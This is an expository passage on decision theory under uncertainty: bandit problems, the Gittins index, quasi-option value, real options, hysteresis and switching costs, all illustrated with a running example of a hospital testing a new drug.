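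This plan has a total value of 12.9, compared with 12.7 for checking the standard drug first. At a belief of 0.5, the new drug has a higher index than even a standard drug known to yield 1.4. The hospital would therefore test the new drug next whatever the check's result, so it loses nothing by delaying the check. In about 30% of cases, a breakthrough comes within the 2.3 periods and the hospital never needs to check.

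A hospital that starts at 0.25 does better if it instead tries the standard drug first. The total value is then 10.7, compared with 10.5 if it tests the new drug down to the old threshold of 0.167 before checking the standard one.

The calculation changes if the hospital can learn the fallback's value only after returning to it for good. For example, the maker of the standard drug might sell only to hospitals that sign a permanent and exclusive contract. The doctors would still find out whether the drug's payoff is 0.6 or 1.4, but too late to use the answer. A hospital that cares only about its average payoff then needs only the standard drug's mean payoff, which is 1, and should stop testing the new drug at 0.167, as before. The threshold would be the same if the possible payoffs were 0 and 2. Averaging the two thresholds, 0.079 and 0.318, would give 0.199 and end the test too soon. A risk-averse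 hospital would also care how far apart the two possible payoffs are.

With a permanent contract, the total value at a belief of 0.5 is 12.7, the same as with a fallback known to yield 1. Being able to check the fallback and come back raises it to 12.9. Uncertainty about the fallback therefore makes this hospital slightly better off only if it can act on what it finds.

### What the index rule requires

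Hoelzemann and Klein give two conditions for Gittins and Jones's result: the options must be independent, and only the option in use may change. Switching must also be free, since even a small switching cost makes an option's value depend on which one the hospital is using now. The result also requires a constant discount rate. In an interview by Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), in *Celebrating 70*, Berry explains that he and Fristedt proved that no such index exists under any other weighting of patients. The rule therefore does not solve Berry's 1972 problem, in which a fixed number of patients all count equally.

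Independence is often the hardest condition to meet in medicine. If the hospital is unsure about both drugs because its patients are unusually sick, a bad result with one drug should lower the doctors' opinion of the other.

When the fallback's value is also unknown, it can be wrong to stay with an option that has just succeeded. Suppose two patients have the same infection, which is strain A with probability 0.4 and otherwise strain B. The standard drug cures 80% of strain A infections and 30% of strain B infections. The new drug always cures strain A and never cures strain B. The hospital should start with the standard drug, because doing so gives 1.01 expected cures, against 0.98 for starting with the new one. But if the standard drug cures the first patient, the probability of strain A rises to 0.64. The new drug would then cure the second patient with probability 0.64, and the standard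 drug with probability 0.62, so the standard drug's success is a reason to switch to the new one.

Dependence can also remove the reason to experiment. Feldman (1962), in *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, studied a case in which doctors know how well the better and worse of two treatments work, but not which is which. He proved that they should always choose the treatment more likely to be better. A result from either treatment is equally informative about the pair, so they gain nothing by giving the one that looks worse. The break-even belief is therefore the right stopping point here, although it is much too high in the running example.

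The 2023 paper on conditionally independent filtrations proves that the index rule is still optimal under a weaker form of independence. Scully and Terenin argue that comparing each option with a sure payoff is a good way to design a decision rule even without a proof that the rule is optimal, and describe applications where it performs well. This is useful to a hospital that wants a workable rule, but it does not guarantee that the rule is close to the best one for any particular pair of drugs.

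### Options that change with use or neglect

Unlike a new drug, a new operation is something surgeons get better at with practice and worse at when they stop. This breaks the condition that unused options stay the same. Mathematicians call such problems "restless bandits", and in general they have no index solution. Peter Whittle proposed a substitute index that can come close to the best plan. It works only if, in every situation where the fallback is the better choice, it remains so when its payoff rises.

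*Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2017) solves one important class of these problems. The safe option pays a constant amount. The risky option's payoff depends on an unknown type, high or low, and on the decision-maker's skill. Skill never falls while the decision-maker uses the risky option and never rises while they use the safe one. More skill never lowers the risky payoff. In one of the paper's examples, a student decides whether to put effort into schoolwork, and work left undone today makes tomorrow's lessons harder. In another, an unemployed worker gets better at applying for jobs by applying.

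In this class the decision-maker should still stop only once. The earlier argument about swapping the order of the two options still applies, with an extra step. Skill with the risky option decays while it goes unused, whereas the safe option yields the same at any time, so the case for testing first is stronger.

However, the stopping threshold becomes a curve instead of a single number, because the belief at which a team should give up depends on its skill. An experienced surgical team should continue at beliefs where beginners should stop.

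What happens after stopping also differs. In the running example, every hospital that gives up does so when its belief falls to 0.167, and its belief then stays there. A subsidy of 0.1 per period for using the new drug would lower the threshold to 0.141, so all of these hospitals would resume testing, for about half a period if no breakthrough came. In Fryer and Harms's model, those who stop keep losing skill and drift further below the curve. A small subsidy therefore brings back only the few who stopped recently, and the longer a government waits, the larger the subsidy has to be. Fryer and Harms suggest that this could explain why some programmes to raise student achievement do so little, but they derive the effect from a model and do not test it on data.

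Improvement through use can also mean that the test never ends. Kudinova (2023) studies a risky option that the decision-maker can improve only while using it, and contrasts this with standard models, in which the decision-maker always gives up after a long enough wait without news. In the running example, suppose that doctors using a bad new drug find a way to make it good, perhaps by correcting the dose, at an average rate of 0.1 per period. Periods without a breakthrough still lower the hospital's belief that the drug is good, but the chance that the doctors have fixed it raises that belief. The two effects balance at a belief of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A belief that starts at 0.5 therefore never falls below 0.25 and never reaches the old threshold of 0.167. The chance of improvement makes the new drug more valuable, so the true threshold is no higher than the old one, and the hospital should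 never give up.

The stop-once result fails more easily when an option improves without use. If the manufacturer is still refining the new drug, a hospital may do best to test it, go back to the standard drug for a few years, and then test the improved version. The swapping argument also fails if the fallback deteriorates when unused, or if the hospital must pay to keep it available. Each period of testing then makes the fallback less valuable to return to. Fryer and Harms rule this out by assuming that the safe option always has the same payoff.

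## When trying the risky option cannot be undone (from 1974)

A fallback may disappear once people stop using it. A government that dams a wild valley cannot get the valley back if the electricity turns out to be worth less than expected. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied such choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Developing the land is permanent, while leaving it alone keeps both choices open. If the planners will know more about the land's value in a few years, whatever they do now, they have a reason to wait that comparing expected payoffs does not capture. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

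Although a hospital in the bandit problem should often try a new drug that looks worse than the old one, Arrow and Fisher's planners should sometimes leave the land alone even when a project looks better.

### Four versions of one decision

A simplified version of the hospital's problem, with only two periods, shows how both can be right. The standard drug gives a payoff of 1 per period. The new drug gives 2 per period if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and one period of evidence reveals which. Second-period payoffs count 0.9 times as much as first-period ones. The break-even belief is 0.5, as before.

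The maker of the standard drug may keep its plant open even if the hospital, its last customer, stops ordering, or it may then close the plant for good. The hospital may learn about the new drug from a trial abroad that reports after one period whatever the hospital does, or it may learn only by using the drug. The table gives the belief above which the hospital should adopt the new drug now.

| | Free return to the standard drug | No return |
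|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes regardless of use | 0.50 | 0.655 |
| Evidence comes only through use | 0.345 | 0.50 |

If evidence comes regardless and the hospital can return freely, it will later know the truth and have both drugs available, whatever it chooses now. It should therefore compare only the first-period payoffs, 2p and 1, which gives a threshold of p = 0.5.

If evidence comes regardless but the plant would close, adopting now gains 2p − 1 on average in the first period. With probability 1 − p, however, the drug is bad, and the hospital is stuck with a payoff of 0 in the second period when it could have had 1. The gain and the expected loss are equal when

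2p − 1 = 0.9·(1 − p)

which gives p = 1.9/2.9, or 0.655. At a belief of 0.6, the new drug looks better than the old one and the hospital should still wait.

If the hospital can learn only by using the new drug and can switch back freely, it faces the bandit problem again. When p is below 0.5, trying the drug lowers the expected first-period payoff by 1 − 2p. With probability p the drug is good, and the hospital gets 2 in the second period instead of 1. The expected loss of 1 − 2p equals the expected gain of 0.9p when p = 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

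In the last case, the hospital learns about the risky option only by adopting it, and it cannot then switch back. If it adopts, it finds out whether it was right too late to change course. If it waits, it learns nothing and faces the same choice next period with the same belief. Since neither plan lets it act on new evidence, the break-even belief of 0.5 is correct.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines it as the value of waiting when the decision-maker will use the information that arrives later, minus its value when they ignore that information.

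Take the hospital that would lose its standard drug, at a belief of 0.6, with the foreign trial due to report. These are its total payoffs:

- Adopting now yields 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.28.
- Waiting, and then choosing as if no trial had reported, yields 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.08.
- Waiting, and then choosing on the trial's result, yields 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 2.44.

The quasi-option value is 2.44 − 2.08 = 0.36. A hospital that ignored the trial would compare 2.28 for adopting with 2.08 for waiting, and adopt too early. Fisher and Hanemann describe the correction as a notional tax on the irreversible choice. With a tax of 0.36, adopting is worth 1.92, which is less than 2.08, so the hospital waits.

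Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note to answer A. M. Freeman, who had argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. They replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. At a belief of 0.7, the quasi-option value is 0.27, but adopting now yields 2.66 and waiting for the trial yields 2.53, so the hospital should adopt now. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility counts against an action without ruling it out.

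They agreed with Freeman that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then use it in a decision. An analyst who has calculated the 2.44 has already included it, so adding another 0.36 would count it twice. The correction is for analysts who replace an uncertain future payoff with its average, a common shortcut in cost-benefit analysis.

### Why two theories seem to give opposite advice

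Economists call the right to make, postpone or abandon an investment a "real option", by analogy with the options that traders buy on shares. In real-options models, the best policy is usually more cautious than one based only on comparing expected payoffs, while in bandit models it is usually less cautious.

The standard bandit and real-options problems belong to different cells of the table. In the bandit problem, the hospital can learn about the new drug only by using it and can go back, so using the drug gives it a better-informed choice later. In the real-options problem, information arrives whether or not the hospital adopts the drug, and adopting it rules out a later choice. The thresholds are 0.345 for the bandit problem and 0.655 for the real-options problem, equally far below and above 0.5.

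Which advice to follow therefore depends on where the evidence will come from. Fisher and Hanemann call learning "dependent" if the evidence can come only from the development itself, and "independent" if it can come from separate research. Oil companies off California faced dependent learning, because they could find out whether a structure held commercial quantities of oil only by drilling exploratory wells. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are unusual in environmental policy, where the main uncertainty is often about the value of what development would destroy. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest, though somebody has to fund and organise the research.

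Even when the hospital can learn about the new drug only by using it, a small trial may be enough. Suppose the maker of the old drug permanently cuts its capacity in line with the hospital's orders. A hospital that moves 10% of its patients to the new drug then loses the old drug for only those 10%. If their results reveal the new drug's quality, this small trial is better than staying with the old drug at any belief above 0.16. Moving everyone is better than the small trial only above 0.655, the same threshold as when the evidence comes from abroad. If only a full switch would reveal the new drug's quality, the threshold for switching stays at 0.5. Fisher and Hanemann therefore say that the right policy depends on how quickly the returns to further testing diminish.

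### When a project should be worth twice its cost

The hospital's evidence arrives all at once, but for many investments, news arrives continuously and never removes the uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to make an irreversible investment whose value fluctuates randomly. One of their examples is a canal through the Everglades. The government can delay building it but cannot restore the ecology afterwards.

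Let V be what the finished project would be worth today and I the cost of building it. V has a volatility of σ per year, and r is the discount rate. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value, which the investor gives up by waiting. If the opportunity never expires, the investor should build as soon as

V ≥ I·β/(β − 1)

where β is the positive solution of

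½σ²·β(β − 1) + (r − δ)·β = r

If volatility is 20% and the discount and payout rates are both 4%, the middle term is zero. This leaves 0.02·β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β = 2 and β/(β − 1) = 2. The investor should therefore wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. These assumptions are not extreme, since McDonald and Siegel give 20% as the yearly volatility of the stock market.

Suppose the project costs 10 million to build and would be worth 15 million. Building it now brings a profit of 5 million. The right to build it later, at the best moment, is worth (20 − 10) × (15/20)² = 5.6 million, so the investor should wait. If the project would be worth 20 million, building now and keeping the right to build later are both worth 10 million, so there is no reason to wait.

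More volatility makes waiting more attractive, because the investor can profit if the project's value rises and decline to build if it falls. The investor should wait until the project is worth 3.7 times its cost if volatility is 40%, but only 1.4 times if it is 10%. A higher payout makes waiting more expensive. Raising the payout rate to 8% lowers the multiple from 2 to 1.4.

The model assumes that the investment is permanent and that the investor can see the project's value change without building it. An investor who could learn that value only by building would not have this reason to wait. Economists have applied similar methods to firms that can pay to enter a market and pay again to leave.

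### Resale as a second option

Few investments are entirely irreversible, since a firm can often resell equipment for part of what it paid. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, treat the chance to resell as an option. A firm that invests gives up a "call" option, the right to buy the same equipment later when it knows more, which is a reason to wait. It also gains a "put" option, the right to sell the equipment later if the news is bad, which is a reason to invest now.

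All four of the hospital's thresholds follow from this. First compare committing to the new drug for both periods, worth 1.9 × 2p = 3.8p, with keeping the standard drug for both, worth 1.9. The hospital's call is the chance to move to the new drug once it knows that the drug is good. This is worth 0.9·p, but the hospital has it only if evidence comes without use. Its put is the chance to leave the new drug once it knows that the drug is bad. This is worth 0.9·(1 − p), but the hospital has it only if it can return. It should adopt now if

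3.8p + put ≥ 1.9 + call

The threshold is 0.655 with only the call and 0.345 with only the put. With both, they cancel at a belief of 0.5, where each is worth 0.45. With neither, no correction is needed.

Partial resale puts the threshold between 0.5 and 0.655. Suppose the hospital cannot get the standard drug back, but if the new drug turns out to be bad, it can sell the equipment it bought for that drug and recover 0.5 in the second period. The threshold is then 0.592. If adopting the new drug in the second period would also cost 0.5 more than adopting it now, the call (the option to adopt later) loses half its value, and the threshold returns to 0.5.

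Abel and colleagues conclude that irreversibility alone does not justify delay. It removes the put (the option to sell the investment later), but an investor gains from waiting only if investing later is still possible. They also find that greater uncertainty can encourage or discourage investment, because it usually raises the value of both the put and the option to invest later. In McDonald and Siegel's model the investor has no put, so more volatility favours waiting if investors are indifferent to risk. The effect can reverse if they are risk-averse.

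An investor should be careful about counting on resale. A steel company will want to sell a mill when demand for steel is low, and other steel companies will not want to buy one then. Its office furniture is easier to sell because firms in other industries can use it.

### When better information is no argument for caution

Many people have drawn a general lesson from this work, including law professor Cass Sunstein, whose *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm. Under this principle, society pays a premium to keep things as they are so that it stays flexible while it gathers information. Sunstein sees the idea as implicit in the US National Environmental Policy Act's emphasis on irreversible losses.

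The premium makes sense only if the information will arrive. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If a ban on the new drug also stopped the trial abroad, waiting would have no extra value for the hospital that cannot return (the bottom row of the table).

The prospect of better information does not always favour caution. Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered choices that were all-or-nothing or had benefits proportional to their size. In 1980 Larry Epstein studied a wider class of problems and found that expecting better information could justify either more or less of an irreversible action now.

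For example, suppose a clinic can buy a scanner for 2, but must order it now to use it next year and cannot return it. Next year the clinic can hire staff to run the scanner for 4, and it will earn fees of either 10 or 0, with equal probability. If it has to hire before it knows the fees, the scanner brings in 5 − 4 = 1 on average, which does not cover its cost. If it will know the fees first, it will hire only when they are 10. The scanner then brings in (10 − 4) / 2 = 3 on average, so the clinic should buy it. Better information makes this irreversible purchase worthwhile because the clinic can earn the high fees only if it already has the scanner.

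*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) sets out Epstein's condition, which distinguishes the two cases. The condition depends on how much the first-period choice adds to later payoffs, as a function of q, the belief the decision-maker will hold by then. For the clinic, where q is the probability of high fees, the scanner adds 10q − 4, or zero if that is negative. This function is convex (it bends upwards), so its average over good and bad news is higher than its value at the average belief, and better information favours doing more now. For the hospital that loses its fallback, adopting early adds 2q − 1 in the second period, or zero if that is positive. This function is concave (it bends downwards), so better information favours doing less. If the function is neither convex nor concave, the condition does not determine whether better information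 favours doing more or less.

Climate policy is the most important case that Epstein's result does not settle. Some economists had argued that governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions more today because they will know more about the damage later. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. Governments may still have good reasons to cut emissions now, but Epstein's result does not show that the prospect of learning more is one of them.

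Attitudes to risk matter too. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a product that may be harmful and whose effects scientists will gradually come to understand. They find that expected scientific progress justifies using less today only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future leads people to save. Expecting to know more later reduces the need to hold back now, because people can use that knowledge to avoid the worst mistakes. In the most widely used family of preferences, the condition fails for anyone who gains less satisfaction from each doubling of consumption than from the one before.

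Narain and colleagues think economists have made too much of these exceptions. They argue that several of the published conditions are sufficient for the cautious result but not necessary, so caution may still be right when a condition fails. They point out that in a problem like the clinic's, the cautious result holds again if the firm can also adjust its equipment after the news arrives. A clinic that could buy the scanner next year at the same price would wait and buy it only if fees were high. They concede that some exceptions are genuine. According to *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), the cautious result fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another.

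A simpler objection to waiting is that delay can be irreversible too. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, gives the example of building a research field to work on a serious danger. Each year of delay leaves the field less time to work before the problem is solved or the catastrophe happens, and a chance to influence policy may pass in the meantime.

The hospital's loss from waiting already includes the patients who miss a good drug in the first period, but not the risk that the new drug will be unavailable later. If the maker has a 0.5 probability of stopping new sales after the first period, the threshold for the hospital that cannot return falls from 0.655 to 0.567. If the maker is certain to stop, the threshold falls to 0.5. A hospital that can return should then adopt at any belief above 0.345, even though the trial abroad will produce results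 whether or not it adopts. News that a drug is good has no value to a hospital that can no longer buy it, so the thresholds in this case are the same as when evidence comes only from using the drug.

McDonald and Siegel's rule changes similarly. They show that a risk that the project will suddenly become worthless has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Adding a 4% yearly chance of that happening to the earlier example lowers the multiple at which to build from 2 to about 1.6.

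### How people time an irreversible investment

Few people could derive McDonald and Siegel's rule, and surveys suggest that fewer than 30% of large corporations use real-options theory. But managers might still learn roughly when to invest from experience. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) tested this with investments whose value moved at random on a screen.

According to Oprea and colleagues' 2007 draft, 69 students each played 80 rounds. In each round, an investment's value started equal to its cost and changed five times a second. A student could invest at any moment and earn the difference between value and cost, but the opportunity could vanish without warning. The researchers told the students the odds. The best plan was to invest once the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin, which depended on the version of the game.

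| Version of the game | Best premium | Average premium, all rounds | Average premium, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Medium A | 49% | 32% | 37% |
| Medium B | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 61% | 80% |

In 56% of rounds, the opportunity vanished before the student invested, and this happened more often to students waiting for a high premium. The averages correct for this with a method medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

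Students waited longer in the versions where they should have, but they invested too early in three of the four. They improved with practice, although in the two medium versions they still ended a fifth to a quarter below the best premium. The 80% average in the last rounds of the high version overstates how well individual students did, because they differed much more by then. Waiting somewhat too long reduced earnings only slightly in that version, so students who overshot got weak feedback.

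They seem to have learned from their regrets. After investing too early, they tended to demand a higher premium, and after losing an opportunity, they tended to accept a lower one. In the researchers' simulations, people who kept adjusting this way ended up close to the best plan.

People in the bandit experiments mostly gave up on the unknown option too soon, whereas the students in this one committed too soon. Ambiguity aversion could explain giving up too soon but hardly committing too soon, because these students knew the odds. Oprea and colleagues' analysis suggests that risk aversion played at most a minor part. Short-sightedness could explain both mistakes, since in each case people gave too little weight to a choice they could make later.

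The students also had 80 attempts and could see how the value changed after they had invested, whereas a government deciding whether to dam a valley gets one attempt and never learns what the valley would have been worth if left undammed.

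## When going back is possible but costly (from 1989)

In the earlier examples, hospitals could either go back to the standard drug for free or not go back at all. Most real hospitals could go back, but at a cost. Economists first worked out the effect of such costs for firms that enter and leave a market.

### Slow to enter and slow to leave

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that pays to enter a market and may have to pay again to leave, while the price of its product moves at random. He treats an idle firm and an active firm as options on each other, because the owner of either can turn it into the other at a cost. The best policy has two trigger prices. The firm should enter only at a price above its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leave only at a price below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between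 the two triggers, it should carry on as it is. Dixit calls this effect "hysteresis", the physics term for an effect that persists after its cause has gone.

Suppose a mine costs 1 per year to run and 4 to open, and closing it is free. The interest rate is 2.5%, and the price of a year's output has no trend and a volatility of 10% per year. An owner who expected the price to stay where it is would open the mine at 1.10, which covers the running cost and interest on the opening cost, and close it at any price below 1. Because the price moves at random, the owner should wait to open the mine until the price reaches 1.47, and wait to close it until the price falls to 0.77. The owner should keep an open mine running at a loss of up to 0.23 per year, because reopening it if the price recovered would cost another 4.

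Dixit found that hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small. For the mine, if opening costs only 0.04, a hundredth as much, the triggers are 1.07 and 0.94, and the gap between them is still about a fifth as wide as before. When the price has only just passed the point where free switching would be worthwhile, the owner gains very little by switching, so even a tiny cost is reason enough to wait.

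These results assume a particular kind of random price. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, covers a much broader class of random prices and shows that the gap still tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but the effect of more volatility depends on how the price moves. Longer-lasting shocks make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave, presumably because a low price is then less likely to recover soon.

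### Two thresholds for the hospital

In the running example, suppose that starting the new drug is free but going back to the standard drug costs 2, a fifth of the fallback's capital value of 10.

A hospital that gives up now gets an income worth 10 and pays 2, so giving up is worth 8. That is as much as a free return to a fallback that pays 0.8 per period. The stopping threshold therefore comes from the earlier formula for p*, with s − r·K in place of s, where K is the reversion cost:

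stopping threshold = r·(s − r·K) / (r·g + λ·(g − s + r·K)) = 0.08 / 0.68 = 0.118

The starting threshold needs a second calculation. A hospital still on the standard drug gets 1 per period by staying there. If it starts the new drug, it will test until its belief falls to 0.118 and then accept the equivalent of 0.8. The formula that Keller and colleagues give for the value of testing, with 0.8 and 0.118 in place of s and p*, becomes the left-hand side of this equation:

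2p + 0.64·(1 − p)·[Ω(p)/7.5]^(1/4) = 1

Ω(p) is again the odds against the new drug being good, and 7.5 is those odds at the stopping threshold. The solution is p = 0.355. A hospital that starts at this belief has a 73% chance of giving up later and paying the cost of 2.

The table repeats the calculation for other costs. These are original calculations with Keller and colleagues' formula and do not come from their paper.

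| Reversion cost | Stopping threshold | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.304 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.500 |

If two hospitals have the same belief of 0.25 and face a reversion cost of 2, the one already testing the new drug should continue for up to 2.3 more periods, while the one using the standard drug should not start testing the new one.

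Small costs also matter here, mainly for the decision to start testing. A reversion cost of 0.1 barely changes the stopping threshold but raises the starting threshold by 0.044, almost a quarter of the rise caused by a cost twenty times as large. At a belief of 0.21, testing is worth only 0.09 more than staying with the standard drug if going back is free, and the likely cost of going back cancels that gain.

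A hospital that does start should be more persistent. From a belief of 0.5, it should wait 5.0 periods for a breakthrough instead of 4.0, which lowers its chance of abandoning a good drug from 20% to 13%. Once it gives up, it still should not start again, because its belief by then is far below the level that would justify restarting. *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs* proves a similar result for a fixed number of trials with one known and one unknown option. The best plan keeps both the stopping rule and the rule of staying with an option that has just succeeded.

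A reversion cost of 10 cancels everything the hospital would gain by going back, so the hospital never gives up the new drug once it has started. Trying the drug then amounts to adopting it permanently, and the hospital should do so only if its belief is above the break-even level of 0.5. This is the same threshold as for the hospital that could learn only through use and could not return. Raising the cost above 10 changes nothing. As long as evidence comes only through use, a reversion cost can remove the case for testing a drug that looks worse than the old one, but it is not a reason to refuse a drug that looks better.

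### How this differs from the sunk-cost fallacy

In the table, the hospital keeps using a disappointing drug only because switching away from it would be expensive. The hospital has not yet paid that cost and can still avoid it, so this is not the sunk-cost fallacy, though it may look like it. People commit that fallacy when they continue with something because of what they have already spent on it.

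Suppose instead that the hospital must pay 2 to start the new drug and can go back for free. It should be even more careful about starting, because it is certain to pay, and the starting threshold is 0.442. Once it has paid, it cannot recover the money, so the stopping threshold is 0.167, the same as if starting had been free. A hospital that continued until its belief fell to 0.118, to justify the money it had spent, would test for one period too long and lose 0.14 on average, measured from the moment it should have stopped.

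Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, give an equivalence between leaving costs and start-up costs. For the hospital, a cost of 2 on leaving the new drug has the same effect as paying 2 to start using it and then receiving 0.2 per period, the interest on 2 at a rate of 0.1, for as long as it uses the drug. This income gives the hospital a reason to stay with the drug, which an ordinary start-up cost does not.

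The owner of Dixit's mine pays only to open it but still has good reason to run it at a loss, because the price could recover while the mine is closed and the owner would then have to pay the opening cost again. The hospital's belief, by contrast, cannot recover after it goes back, so it will never want to start again and has no second start-up cost to avoid. If news about the new drug could arrive from elsewhere, the hospital would be more like the mine owner.

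Behaviour alone does not show why a firm persists. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait to invest until the price is well above long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods while absorbing losses. His theory explains both habits, but managers who could not bear to write off their investments would also stay in business at a loss. To tell the two explanations apart, an observer would need to know what leaving, and perhaps coming back, would cost the firm.

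### Why a single index no longer works

The two thresholds fully solve the problem when one option is known and the other is unknown. The problem is harder when a hospital has several drugs of uncertain effectiveness. The Gittins index picks the right drug when switching is free, and Banks and Sundaram asked whether any index could still do so when switching has a cost.

They let a drug's index depend on whether the hospital is already using that drug. They also assume that the cost of leaving a drug does not depend on which drug replaces it. Even so, they prove that no index gives the best choice in every problem, including when every switch costs the same.

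They assume that such an index exists and derive a contradiction. Their numerical example can be put in terms of drugs. A hospital is using drug A and can switch to drug B at a cost of 0.5. Each drug either always works, with a payoff of 1 per period, or never works, and one period of use reveals which. Drug A works with probability 3/17, or about 0.18, and drug B with probability 0.54. Payoffs in each period count half as much as those in the period before.

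The hospital has two sensible plans:

- It can use A for one more period and switch to B only if A fails. This is worth 0.592.
- It can switch to B now, which is worth 0.580.

The hospital should therefore stay with A for now. To find the indices, Banks and Sundaram compare each drug with drugs of known payoff. A known drug's index equals its payoff if the drug is in use and is 0.25 lower if it is not. The 0.25 is the switching cost spread over all later periods. A's index is 0.300 and B's is 0.302, so a hospital following the index rule would wrongly switch to B.

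The error arises because what the hospital would do if B failed depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a known drug with a payoff of 0.302 per period, going back is worth 0.60 in total and costs 0.5, so the hospital would go back. B's index includes the value of that choice. If the alternative is A, which is worth only 0.35 in total, the hospital would not go back, because the cost is still 0.5. B's index should then be only 0.29. The right value for B therefore depends on what else is available, but an index must depend on B alone.

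The hospital in this example loses only 0.012 by following the index, about 2% of the total. Banks and Sundaram prove that an index rule is sometimes wrong, but not how much a hospital would usually lose by using one. They also point out that an index rule is still optimal in Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, where a person pays once to open a box and can return to it for free. The kind of cost therefore matters as well as its size. Training staff on a drug once, if they never forget, is less of a problem for the index rule than retraining them at every switch.

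Later researchers have found only partial answers. In 1996 Asawa and Teneketzis gave each option two numbers. The "continuation index", which is the ordinary Gittins index, applies when the option is in use, and the "switching index" applies when it is not. According to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits*, this pair only partly describes the best policy. Asawa and Teneketzis's method of calculating both indices together took eight times as much arithmetic as calculating the Gittins index alone, and the later paper offers a faster method.

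### Paying to keep an option alive

A hospital can sometimes avoid a reversion cost by paying throughout the test to keep the fallback ready. It could keep a few staff in practice with the standard drug, for example, or continue a small supply contract.

Forand (2015), in *Keeping Your Options Open*, studied this kind of cost for a firm with two uncertain projects that needs only one success. The firm can work on only one project at a time, and must either pay upkeep on the other or discard it for good. If there were no upkeep costs, the firm should always work on the project more likely to be good, but with them it should sometimes work on the weaker project first.

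His simplest example has three trials. A good project succeeds in any trial with probability 0.4, and a success is worth 1. Each trial costs 0.06, and upkeep on an idle project costs 0.015 per period. Project A is good with probability 0.45 and project B with probability 0.325.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Discard B at once and try A up to three times | 0.201 |
| Try A twice while keeping B, then try B | 0.201 |
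| Try B once while keeping A, then discard B and try A twice | 0.211 |

The last two plans have the same overall chance of success because they contain the same three trials. But the firm that starts with B pays upkeep for only one period and can then discard B, knowing it has failed. If B's probability of being good were only 0.25, the firm should discard it at once.

Forand proves that this reversal is a general feature of his model. Unless upkeep is so expensive that the firm should always discard the weaker project immediately, the firm should try that project first at some beliefs. This is the weaker project's last trial, and the firm must discard it before going back to the stronger one. The firm is trying to find out quickly whether it can stop paying for the weaker project's upkeep, though an observer who did not know about the upkeep would think it was clinging to a failing project.

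In an earlier draft, *Experimentation with Costly Project Maintenance*, Forand (2010) compares upkeep to the salaries of a sports team's substitutes. He notes that upkeep differs from a switching cost because the team learns nothing about its substitutes while paying them to sit on the bench, whereas a coach who pays a switching cost at least sees the new player in action.

Upkeep also affects the hospital differently from a reversion cost. Suppose that keeping the standard drug available costs 0.1 per period during the test, and that the hospital loses the drug permanently if it stops paying. Upkeep is simply a further cost of testing, so with m for upkeep, the condition for stopping becomes

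s + m − g·p = λ·p·(g − s)/r

Upkeep raises the threshold for both starting and stopping from 0.167 to 0.183, so it does not create a range in which the hospital should stay with whatever it is using. Upkeep makes the hospital give up sooner, while a reversion cost makes it give up later. If its belief is above about 0.92, the hospital should not pay upkeep, because it is too unlikely to need the standard drug to justify keeping it available.

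Forand suggests studying the two costs together, since restarting a project may cost a firm more if it has not maintained it. In the running example, at a belief of 0.5, testing is worth 12.4 if the hospital pays upkeep of 0.1 per period and can return for free. It is worth 11.9 if the hospital pays no upkeep but must pay 2 to return. By the same calculation, paying for upkeep is better as long as it costs less than about 0.32 per period, nearly a third of what the fallback yields.

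### What a rehearsal of the return is worth

Now suppose the fallback's value is uncertain again and returning to it is costly. The hospital is about to open a ward for sicker patients. On this ward the standard drug will yield either 0.6 or 1.4 per period, with equal probability, and going back to it from the new drug will cost 2.

If the hospital learns the standard drug's value before it chooses, its starting threshold is 0.219 when the value is 0.6 and 0.546 when it is 1.4. If it learns the value only after a final choice, it should again use the average value of 1, which gives a starting threshold of 0.355. This could be much higher or much lower than the threshold it would use if it knew the value.

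A rehearsal lets the hospital learn in time how well the standard drug performs. Doctors could treat a few similar patients with the standard drug before the ward opens, or start with the new drug and later move a few patients back for a short time. The table shows the total value of each plan, assuming the rehearsal is free and reveals the standard drug's value exactly. Like the thresholds above, these figures are original calculations based on the running example.

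| Belief | No rehearsal | Rehearsal during the test | Rehearsal before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 0.355 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
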